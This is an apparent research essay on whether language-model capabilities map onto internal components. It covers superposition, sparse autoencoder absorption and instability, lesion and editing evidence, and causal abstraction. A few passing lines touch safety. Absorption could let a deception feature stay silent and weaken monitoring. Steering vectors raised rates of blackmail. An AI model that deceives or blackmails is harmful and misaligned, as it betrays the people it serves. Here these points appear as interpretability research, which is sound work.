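If familiar names are a poor guide, researchers could try to derive better ones from data, as some neuroscientists have done for the mind. For example, they could give many models many tests, see which scores rise and fall together, and use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that would account for the pattern. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

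In a more recent analysis, the research organization Epoch AI found one dominant dimension of general capability in 2025. Epoch called the second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models scored highly on it. Models with high scores did well on tasks that involve acting over many steps and relatively badly on vision and mathematics. This contrast probably reflects companies' training priorities more than how abilities fit together inside any one model.

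That is a general weakness of the approach. Factor analysis explains differences between models, and those differences have causes outside the models. If companies that spend more on training produce models better at both French and chemistry, the two scores will rise together, even if no model uses the same components for both.

Factor analysis can also separate tasks that share a mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B answers 98% of sums with numbers below 100 correctly, but only 82% of questions about months within a year. If other models also add well but differ in how well they convert the result to a month, the two scores could be almost unrelated across models. A factor analysis would then separate the two tasks, even though they share the same 28 neurons. Measuring the overlap between tasks inside each model, as Han and colleagues did, tests for shared mechanisms more directly, although the result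 still depends on the choice of tasks.

Factors are more useful for other purposes, such as predicting scores on a new test that measures the same factor as an old one. An evaluator can do this without knowing anything about mechanisms. Factor names need care because the analysis produces only a list of tests with weights, and researchers decide what to call it.

### New words for a model's concepts

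John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that models may have concepts that people lack, and that forcing these into familiar words will distort them. They proposed instead inventing new words that both people and models can use. To teach a model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

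Hewitt and colleagues extended the method later that year to concepts such as flattery and giving incorrect answers, and asked models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They checked explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words and measuring whether they had a similar effect. Some explanations included what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but change the model's behaviour in much the same way.

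The synonyms are the best evidence here that a model's categories can differ from ours. But the researchers mostly chose the concepts themselves, by collecting examples of something they could already recognize, such as a flattering answer. And a word that reliably produces flattery could act through many components rather than one. The method gives researchers a new way to control a model, but they would still have to connect that control to a mechanism.

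Interpretability researchers already coin terms, with mixed results. "Induction head" works well because Olsson and colleagues defined it by what a head does with repeated random tokens, so anyone can check whether a head qualifies. They treated its role in in-context learning as a separate hypothesis, so later researchers could reject much of that hypothesis and keep the term. "Knowledge neurons", by contrast, were named for a disputed interpretation of what they do.

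### What a model can do and how it does it

All these remedies are based on the assumption that the names of capabilities ought to match something inside the model. In 2024, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin gave an account of capability that doesn't require such a match. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it when it tried, and much of their work goes into defining "trying" precisely for a machine learning model. On this view, a claim that a model can add is about its success at adding, so a pocket calculator, Claude and a child can all have the capability even if they share no mechanism.

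This is a good reason to keep "addition" on the list of capabilities even though it has no single mechanism. It also limits what researchers can conclude from a mechanism, because another model that lacks the 28 neurons, or anything like them, might still be able to add. Researchers would have to test it to find out.

Defining a capability by success helps less when the capability's name is ambiguous. The definition makes explicit that researchers must choose what counts as success, but it doesn't settle the choice. For in-context learning, success could mean answering correctly after a few examples or predicting the 500th token better than the 50th. For knowledge, researchers have to decide whether a model that gives Canada's capital in response to one wording of a question must also give it in response to others.

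Mechanisms still matter to evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?". A test that scored only the answers would count this as a failure at calendar arithmetic. But when Feucht and colleagues took the model's activity on month questions it got wrong and copied it into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the correct total for the month question 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly (10 + 20 = 30, for example) but failed to convert the total into a month (June).

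## Does each component have one job?

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, and in both cases they add two numbers. Many components are harder to describe because they respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these components polysemantic. Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Better names for capabilities wouldn't solve this problem. If a neuron takes part in ten unrelated capabilities, the mistake may be treating the neuron as the unit of analysis.

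### Storing three features in two neurons

A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features if they overlap slightly.

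Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120° apart, where the two numbers are the activations of the two neurons:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three features change the activation of the first neuron, and both B and C change the second. Someone who studied either neuron alone would find that it responds to unrelated features.

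To read how active a feature is, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. But the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is absent. This false signal is called interference. A network can remove it with a ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

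| Active features | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one of the three features is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes such interference as the distortion that comes with greater capacity.

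The exchange is worthwhile only if the features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on about 1% of the inputs where any are active. If each is active on half of all inputs, that share is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the term "partial representation" for storing some but not all of the extra features, as in the four-feature case.

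These experiments show that superposition can occur and why it would be useful, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition, because a network with enough neurons for all its features could still spread each feature over several of them.

### One neuron, three meanings

A neuron can also seem to have one clear meaning when it doesn't. In 2021, researchers at Google looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, their term for single entries in the final layer of BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

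*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than a random direction.

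Their main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be similar to one another, but they differ from one dataset to the next. Neuron 221 may not represent songs, dated events or taking things out of pockets. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, which is still good advice for anyone who labels a feature by its strongest examples.

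### Attention heads with several jobs

Larger components can also have more than one job. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention layers and examined the ten features that each of the model's 144 attention heads contributed to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

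In a test that did not use the autoencoders, ablating one head in layer 10 hurt performance on two unrelated tasks more than ablating any other head in that layer. One task was to copy a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" when the text reaches "Image 5/". The other was to predict the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

The 90% estimate depends on what people count as related. A head that looks up the last time a word appeared and repeats whatever followed it might contribute to features for "board", "you" and Italian text. A researcher who missed the common pattern would say the head had three jobs. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed patterns like this.

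Some combinations of functions are hard to explain as a single job. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that help a model continue a sequence, for instance from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2". These continuations are easy to describe as one job, but one such head also helps complete acronyms. For example, it attends to "Defense" when the next token is "OSD".

Heads with the same label can also do different jobs. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5 that seem redundant, since both match the current text to earlier text. Kissane and colleagues tested them on repeated sequences of random tokens. One head's attention to the correct token averaged about 0.7 after a single match. The other's averaged less than 0.3 after a single match but more than 0.7 once at least two tokens in a row matched.

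### One circuit for two tasks

If components are shared, whole circuits might be too. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, the model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a ring to", where the answer is "Anna". In the colour task, it reads about three objects of different colours and must name the colour of one.

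The model solves both tasks in roughly three steps. First, some heads detect a repeated word, which is "Tom" in the name task and the object's name in the colour task. Other heads then use this to steer the model's attention. In the name task, inhibition heads steer it away from "Tom", while in the colour task, different heads steer it towards the object in question. Finally, mover heads copy the word they attend to.

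Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of only 12.9% between neurons for tasks in the same domain, but a model has far fewer heads than neurons, so some overlap is more likely. Merullo and colleagues also studied how the model chooses a plausible end year for an event and how it names capital cities. Only 17–25% of the components in those circuits also belonged to the name or colour circuit. The 78% is probably unusually high, because the researchers chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task.

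The researchers then used what they knew about the name task to improve the model's accuracy on the colour task. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but weren't singling out the wrong colours. The researchers chose three of these heads and a fourth that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. When they forced all four to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

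The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had given the heads information about which answers were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because these heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the researchers had predicted from the name task. This suggests that the inhibition and mover heads work together in the same way on both tasks.

In larger models, the two tasks seem to share the operation more reliably than the heads. They shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, five of the ten heads from the name task played the same role in the colour task, even though they were no longer among the most important. Merullo and colleagues think larger models have more possible paths to an answer, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same path.

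Shared components can also give a false impression of shared reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that heads selected on a symbolic task also affect an ordinary-language version of it. Both versions require a yes or no answer, so the paper warns that the heads may combine the evidence in both or only help to produce the answer. This is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues, because the heads that detect repeated words, which act well before the answer is produced, also overlap a good deal between their two tasks.

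### Replacing neurons with features

The usual remedy for polysemantic neurons is to study sparse autoencoder features instead. In the example with two neurons, an ideal autoencoder would find the three directions A, B and C. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns.

Studying features can explain things that studying whole attention heads doesn't. An earlier study of the name task had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified the signal. Kissane and colleagues found features suggesting that it records whether the name came before or after "and". They tested this without the autoencoder. Replacing the names and adding extra text, while keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the effect. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

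But training also rewards an autoencoder for using only a few features at a time, and this can distort the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that the network represents colour and shape separately.

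Features can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher who wants the broader category can combine the narrower features.

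Absorption, the main subject of their paper, is harder to notice. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word correctly.

The dictionary also had a feature for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, an accurate dictionary would use both features every time the word appears. The autoencoder can use one feature instead of two by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The "short" feature overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far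 the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates it.

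Absorption could be a serious problem for monitoring. If a dictionary has a general feature for deception and another for one kind of lie, the general feature might fail to activate whenever the model tells that lie. Chanin and colleagues tested only spelling, so we don't know how often this happens with deception. But a researcher who labels a feature by the passages that activate it most strongly won't see the passages where it should have activated but didn't.

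### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, from different starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had learned a close match for it. For Pythia-160M, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear interpretations, so a feature that is easy to describe won't necessarily reappear when the starting weights change.

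The results depend on the type and size of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders learned more similar features across training runs, as did an older type that limits the total activation of its features instead of how many are active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

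Removing the features that kept reappearing worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and many responded only to punctuation or fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the model's activations, even though their individual directions differed. Similarly, one person could describe every point in a field by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and southeast, without sharing a single direction. The unstable features therefore probably reflect something real in the network, but an individual one may be an arbitrary choice of direction.

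Several newer methods try to make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on standard tests of interpretability. They also describe several methods from 2025, including one that ties features to typical examples in the data and another that trains the autoencoder on text the model itself wrote. A third orders the features and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the rest. That might also reduce absorption, because a small set of features has no room for a separate "short" feature, so its "starts with S" feature would need to cover that word too.

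A more stable dictionary is not necessarily more accurate. Every run rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so the feature for "short" could absorb "starts with S" in all 96 runs. The "starts with S" feature would then fail to fire on "short", and pooling the runs would not correct the error.

### Is there a right way to divide up a network?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. They argue that autoencoders don't find such a set. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half the size. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

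To test whether features can be broken down, one team trained a second autoencoder on the features' directions. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The parts accounted for 55% of the variation in the original directions. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many features therefore have recognizable parts, though the parts leave out much of what is in the original features.

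Leask and colleagues conclude that if canonical units exist, another method would have to find them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. They think the best division depends on what researchers want to explain or control, just as one biologist may explain a process by its organs and another by its cells. This seems right for choosing between one feature for "L" and two. But a feature that doesn't activate on "short" is still a problem, because anyone who relies on its label will make mistakes.

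Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from its vehicle, the direction or neuron that carries the content. Two dictionaries could contain different vehicles but capture much the same content, which would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' findings on unstable features.

Neuroscientists have faced similar questions. Many brain cells respond to combinations of several things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In their comparison of the two fields, He and colleagues report that studying individual cells was often not enough to explain what the brain was computing, so researchers also look at patterns across many cells. At a larger scale, some neuroscientists have moved from studying single regions to studying networks of regions.

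A sparse autoencoder feature is also a pattern across many neurons. Moving from regions to networks gives neuroscientists fewer, larger units, but the autoencoders that Leask and colleagues studied use up to 98,304 features to describe GPT-2's 768 activations at one layer. Each feature can have a narrower label than a neuron, but explaining a capability may take many more features than neurons.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), a team at Fudan University replaced the 12 attention heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 smaller units, of which 64 are active at a time. They trained the units together to reproduce the original layer's output, with each unit writing along a single direction. About 25% of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" if "you" followed an earlier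 occurrence of the current word, was split almost equally between two heads. Ablating either head alone would remove only about half of this unit, along with parts of many others.

### Three explanations for a shared component

A component that takes part in two unrelated tasks may perform one general operation that both tasks need. It may instead do different things in different contexts, as Burnston argues the visual area MT does. Or researchers may have divided the network incorrectly, so that what they call one component contains parts of several mechanisms.

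If a component performs a general operation, a description based on some tasks should also predict what it does in others. Merullo and colleagues expected the mover heads to help with naming capital cities, and four of the seven heads that did the final step in that task had already been identified as mover heads in the other two tasks. But to answer "Paris" after "The capital of France is", a head can't simply copy the word it attends to. The description has to become something like "moves relevant information from one position to another", which is true of most attention heads. A correct prediction is much weaker evidence of a general operation when the description is this vague.

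If the component contains parts of several mechanisms, researchers should be able to separate them. They could look for one direction in its output whose removal harms only the first task, and another whose removal harms only the second. They should choose the directions on one set of prompts and test them on another, with random directions for comparison. Even the right directions may not separate the mechanisms perfectly. In the example with two neurons, removing A's direction eliminates A but also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Real networks have many more dimensions, so removing one direction should usually have smaller side effects.

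This test works only when no general operation explains both tasks. A mover head could perform the same operation on names and colours but use different directions for each. Removing the colour directions would then harm only the colour task.

If a component's job depends on the context, the same activity should have different effects in different contexts, because later parts of the network respond to it differently. Anthropic's feature for risky code may be an example, since adding a moderate amount of it made a model refuse in one setting and behave worse in others. But that feature could also be a mixture of two that the autoencoder failed to separate. Failing to find separate directions is only weak evidence against a mixture, because the researchers may have searched badly. Specifying the contexts in advance and predicting the effect in each would be a stronger test.

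Kissane and colleagues ablated the whole GPT-2 head that copies digits and completes web addresses, so their experiment can't show which of these explanations is right. Their autoencoder found different features for the two jobs, which suggests that the head contains separate parts. Researchers could test this by removing only the head's contribution to the digit features, then only its contribution to the web-address features, and measuring performance on both tasks each time.

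## Can interventions show that a component implements a capability?

Neuroscientists make reverse inferences largely because they can seldom change a healthy person's brain to see what happens. The strongest reply to their criticisms of reverse inference is that interpretability researchers can freely change the networks they study. If overwriting one neuron changes a network's output, researchers know the neuron was involved without having to guess from its activity.

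The best interventions change a model's behavior in a specific way, rather than just impairing it. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* how researchers trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the model's activations whether the square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. The researchers then edited the activations so that, for instance, the probe for an occupied square read it as empty, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce moves that fit a specific altered board.

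Interventions like this support causal claims. To claim that a component implements a capability, we also have to identify which step of the computation it carries out, and we may not be able to do that even with exact control over the system.

### Double dissociations and the Donkey Kong transistor

Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage, have long used double dissociations as evidence for separate mechanisms. In a double dissociation, one patient can do task A but not task B, and another can do B but not A. With only the first patient, B might simply be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. The second patient rules this out. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Changing the language neurons mostly hurt language tasks, and changing the formal-reasoning neurons mostly hurt formal reasoning.

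David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) that this pattern doesn't require separate modules. He examined a neural network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections goes from spelling to meaning, and another corrects small errors in the meaning. Damage to the first set hurt abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the second hurt concrete words more. Both sets process every word, but concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so they relied more on the correcting connections. Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size and type varied a good deal in their effects, so it is risky to draw conclusions from single patients.

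In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether the chip could still start three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 stopped only one or two.

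Each transistor in the chip is only a switch, and groups of them do simple jobs such as adding binary digits. By the usual standards of lesion studies, some of them are specific to Donkey Kong, but a transistor can seem specific to one game because that game needs an operation that the other two don't use while starting. The causal claims are all true, but the label is wrong because it comes from the researchers' choice of games. Testing a fourth game that needed the same operation would have revealed the mistake.

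Engineers designed this chip to run any program, so it was never going to have parts for particular games, whereas a network that learns from data might. So a label based on a lesion may well be right in a network, but the lesion experiment gives the same result whether the label is right or wrong. Jonas and Kording could record and alter everything in the chip, so better access wouldn't have helped them.

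### Editing a fact somewhere other than where it is

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a network is where the network stores it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy activations from a few adjacent layers of the normal run into the noisy one and measure how much of the lost probability returns. They take the layers that restore the most to be where the fact is stored.

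They then used a method called ROME to edit the weights of one layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the edits worked slightly less well for the facts that tracing placed there most strongly.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

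They suggest this happens because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information about a fact travels when the model runs normally, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Hase and colleagues warn that the successful edits many researchers have used to confirm a localization may not be evidence for it at all, though they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

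*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that the same procedure worked much less well on random sets of 16 heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

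Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the edit to favour true answers. With trained edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit trained across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked this well on their own, and none of the five had done well in the probe test. The original comparison may have favoured the chosen heads because the probe and the fixed edit relied on the same activations.

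A trained edit can put new behaviour into a model without revealing how the model normally works. Similarly, tampering with a television's cable can change the picture, but the picture isn't stored in the cable. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a capability is located in the edited component, unless researchers have searched equally hard, without success, for edits that work elsewhere. Likewise, steering with emotion vectors shows that a direction can make blackmail more common, but not that the direction normally affects how often the model blackmails.

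### When removing a component does little

A component can also contribute to a capability even if the network manages without it. In 2022 Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues found three mover heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the correct name to the output in the name task. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole attention layers in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without having parts switched off at random, a procedure that would have encouraged them to learn backups.

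Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 2 only when that head is inactive. Ablating the head then lowers the score by just 1. Researchers can measure its full contribution of 3 by holding all the later components at their original values while they ablate it. Nobody can do this with a patient, so degeneracy is easier to manage in networks than in brains, provided that researchers look for it.

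Beckmann and Queloz think that parallel mechanisms are normal in language models. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. A model can also contain a mechanism that others usually override. They cite research on syllogisms in which a circuit correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms override it when the conclusion sounds implausible. That circuit carries out real steps of logical reasoning even when those steps don't determine the answer.

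Information can also be easy to read from a network that seems to have no separate part for it. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A probe of a model's activations was over 85% accurate at identifying which of four academic subjects a question belonged to. The researchers also calculated how each neuron's average activity was divided among the subjects. A neuron equally active for all four would have 25% for each, and none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% for any one subject.

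For each subject, they zeroed the 2% of neurons that favoured it most and subtracted the effect of zeroing random neurons. On average, the damage to that subject was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. When they did the same for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, the ratio ranged from 37 to more than 500. They suggest that separate groups of neurons form only where the training text divides into different kinds of tokens. Chinese and code look very different from English prose, but questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary.

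This shows that a successful probe is a poor guide to whether a capability has its own parts. It doesn't show that the model ignores the subject of a question, because the researchers chose neurons by their activity and might have missed others that matter more, and a ratio of 2.4 isn't negligible. The names given to the neurons with clear preferences are also questionable. Zeroing the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did, so "code" is probably too narrow a label.

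### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers who find a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour usually describe it as the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one circuit passes the standard tests. They used a network small enough to search completely, with two layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

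They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each subnetwork, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activity, which gave 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 per subnetwork on average. They also took two possible algorithms for XOR and, for each one, looked for neurons whose activity they could swap between runs with exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places in the network, including some for each algorithm.

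Some of the 85 circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections, because six neurons have only 64 subsets. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wrong description can easily fit. Larger tasks could rule out many of the alternatives. The researchers found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four.

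However, when the researchers increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. None of this proves that large language models have the same problem, but the researchers reasonably ask why it would go away.

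To claim that a network implements a capability is to claim that it performs certain steps, so two explanations that list incompatible steps can't both be right, even if both are useful. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that it doesn't matter which explanation is right if both predict what the network will do and how to change it, since an engineer can use either. This view works well for causal claims, but not for implementation claims.

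### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change what the whole system does, and getting the system to do something different must change the part. Neuron 1160 in pythia-1b seems to pass, because it belongs to a circuit that affects the verb and its activity depends on the subject's number. A calculator's power supply fails, because switching from one sum to another hardly affects it. A neuron that responds to the subject but affects nothing later in the network would also fail.

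Craver's test is more useful for ruling out parts than for determining what they do. The second half of the test is easy to pass in a transformer, because changing the input changes almost every activation at least slightly. A part that passes both halves could still carry out any of several steps in the computation.

Causal abstraction is more demanding because it begins with a specific algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that a system implements an algorithm if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the system, and changing the part has the same effects as changing the variable. The main test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Researchers give one variable the value it would have on a second input, work out what the algorithm would then answer, and check that the network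 gives the same answer when the corresponding activations are swapped in.

Their example uses four inputs, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. The algorithm checks whether the numbers in the first pair match, checks whether the numbers in the second pair match, and answers "yes" if the two results are the same. In a slightly simplified version of their network, each pair has two neurons:

first pair: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
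second pair: ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Both neurons are 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Call the total for the first pair a and for the second pair b. The output is:

ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b))

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". To test whether the first two neurons carry the result of the first comparison, we can copy their values from one run into another:

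| Run | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| First run, with the first pair's neurons from the second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |

The algorithm makes the same prediction. In the first run, only the second pair fails to match. After the swap, neither pair matches, so the two pairs give the same result and the answer should be "yes". Since both of the original answers were "no", the swap can't have simply copied an answer from the other run.

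The test can also rule out algorithms that give all the right answers. An algorithm that compared the first number with the third and the second with the fourth would give the same answer as this one on all 16 possible inputs. But the four neurons have exactly the same activity for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 0, although the first and third numbers match only in the second input. Their activity therefore can't encode whether those two numbers match.

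*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that interventions can have matching effects on a network and an algorithm without showing where the network represents each variable. To locate variables, researchers use a stricter standard called constructive abstraction, in which each variable has its own, non-overlapping set of parts.

### The trouble with flexible mappings

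In real networks a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers first have to find a mapping that turns the activations into a new set of coordinates, one or more of which stand for the variable. Which algorithm they find can depend on which mappings they allow. For example, a system might compare the first pair and separately work out the final answer in a single step, without ever comparing the second pair. Geiger and colleagues show that a mapping can turn this into the two-comparison algorithm, because whether the second pair matches can be worked out from the final answer and the first comparison. Whether the system counts as making the second comparison therefore depends on whether we accept that mapping.

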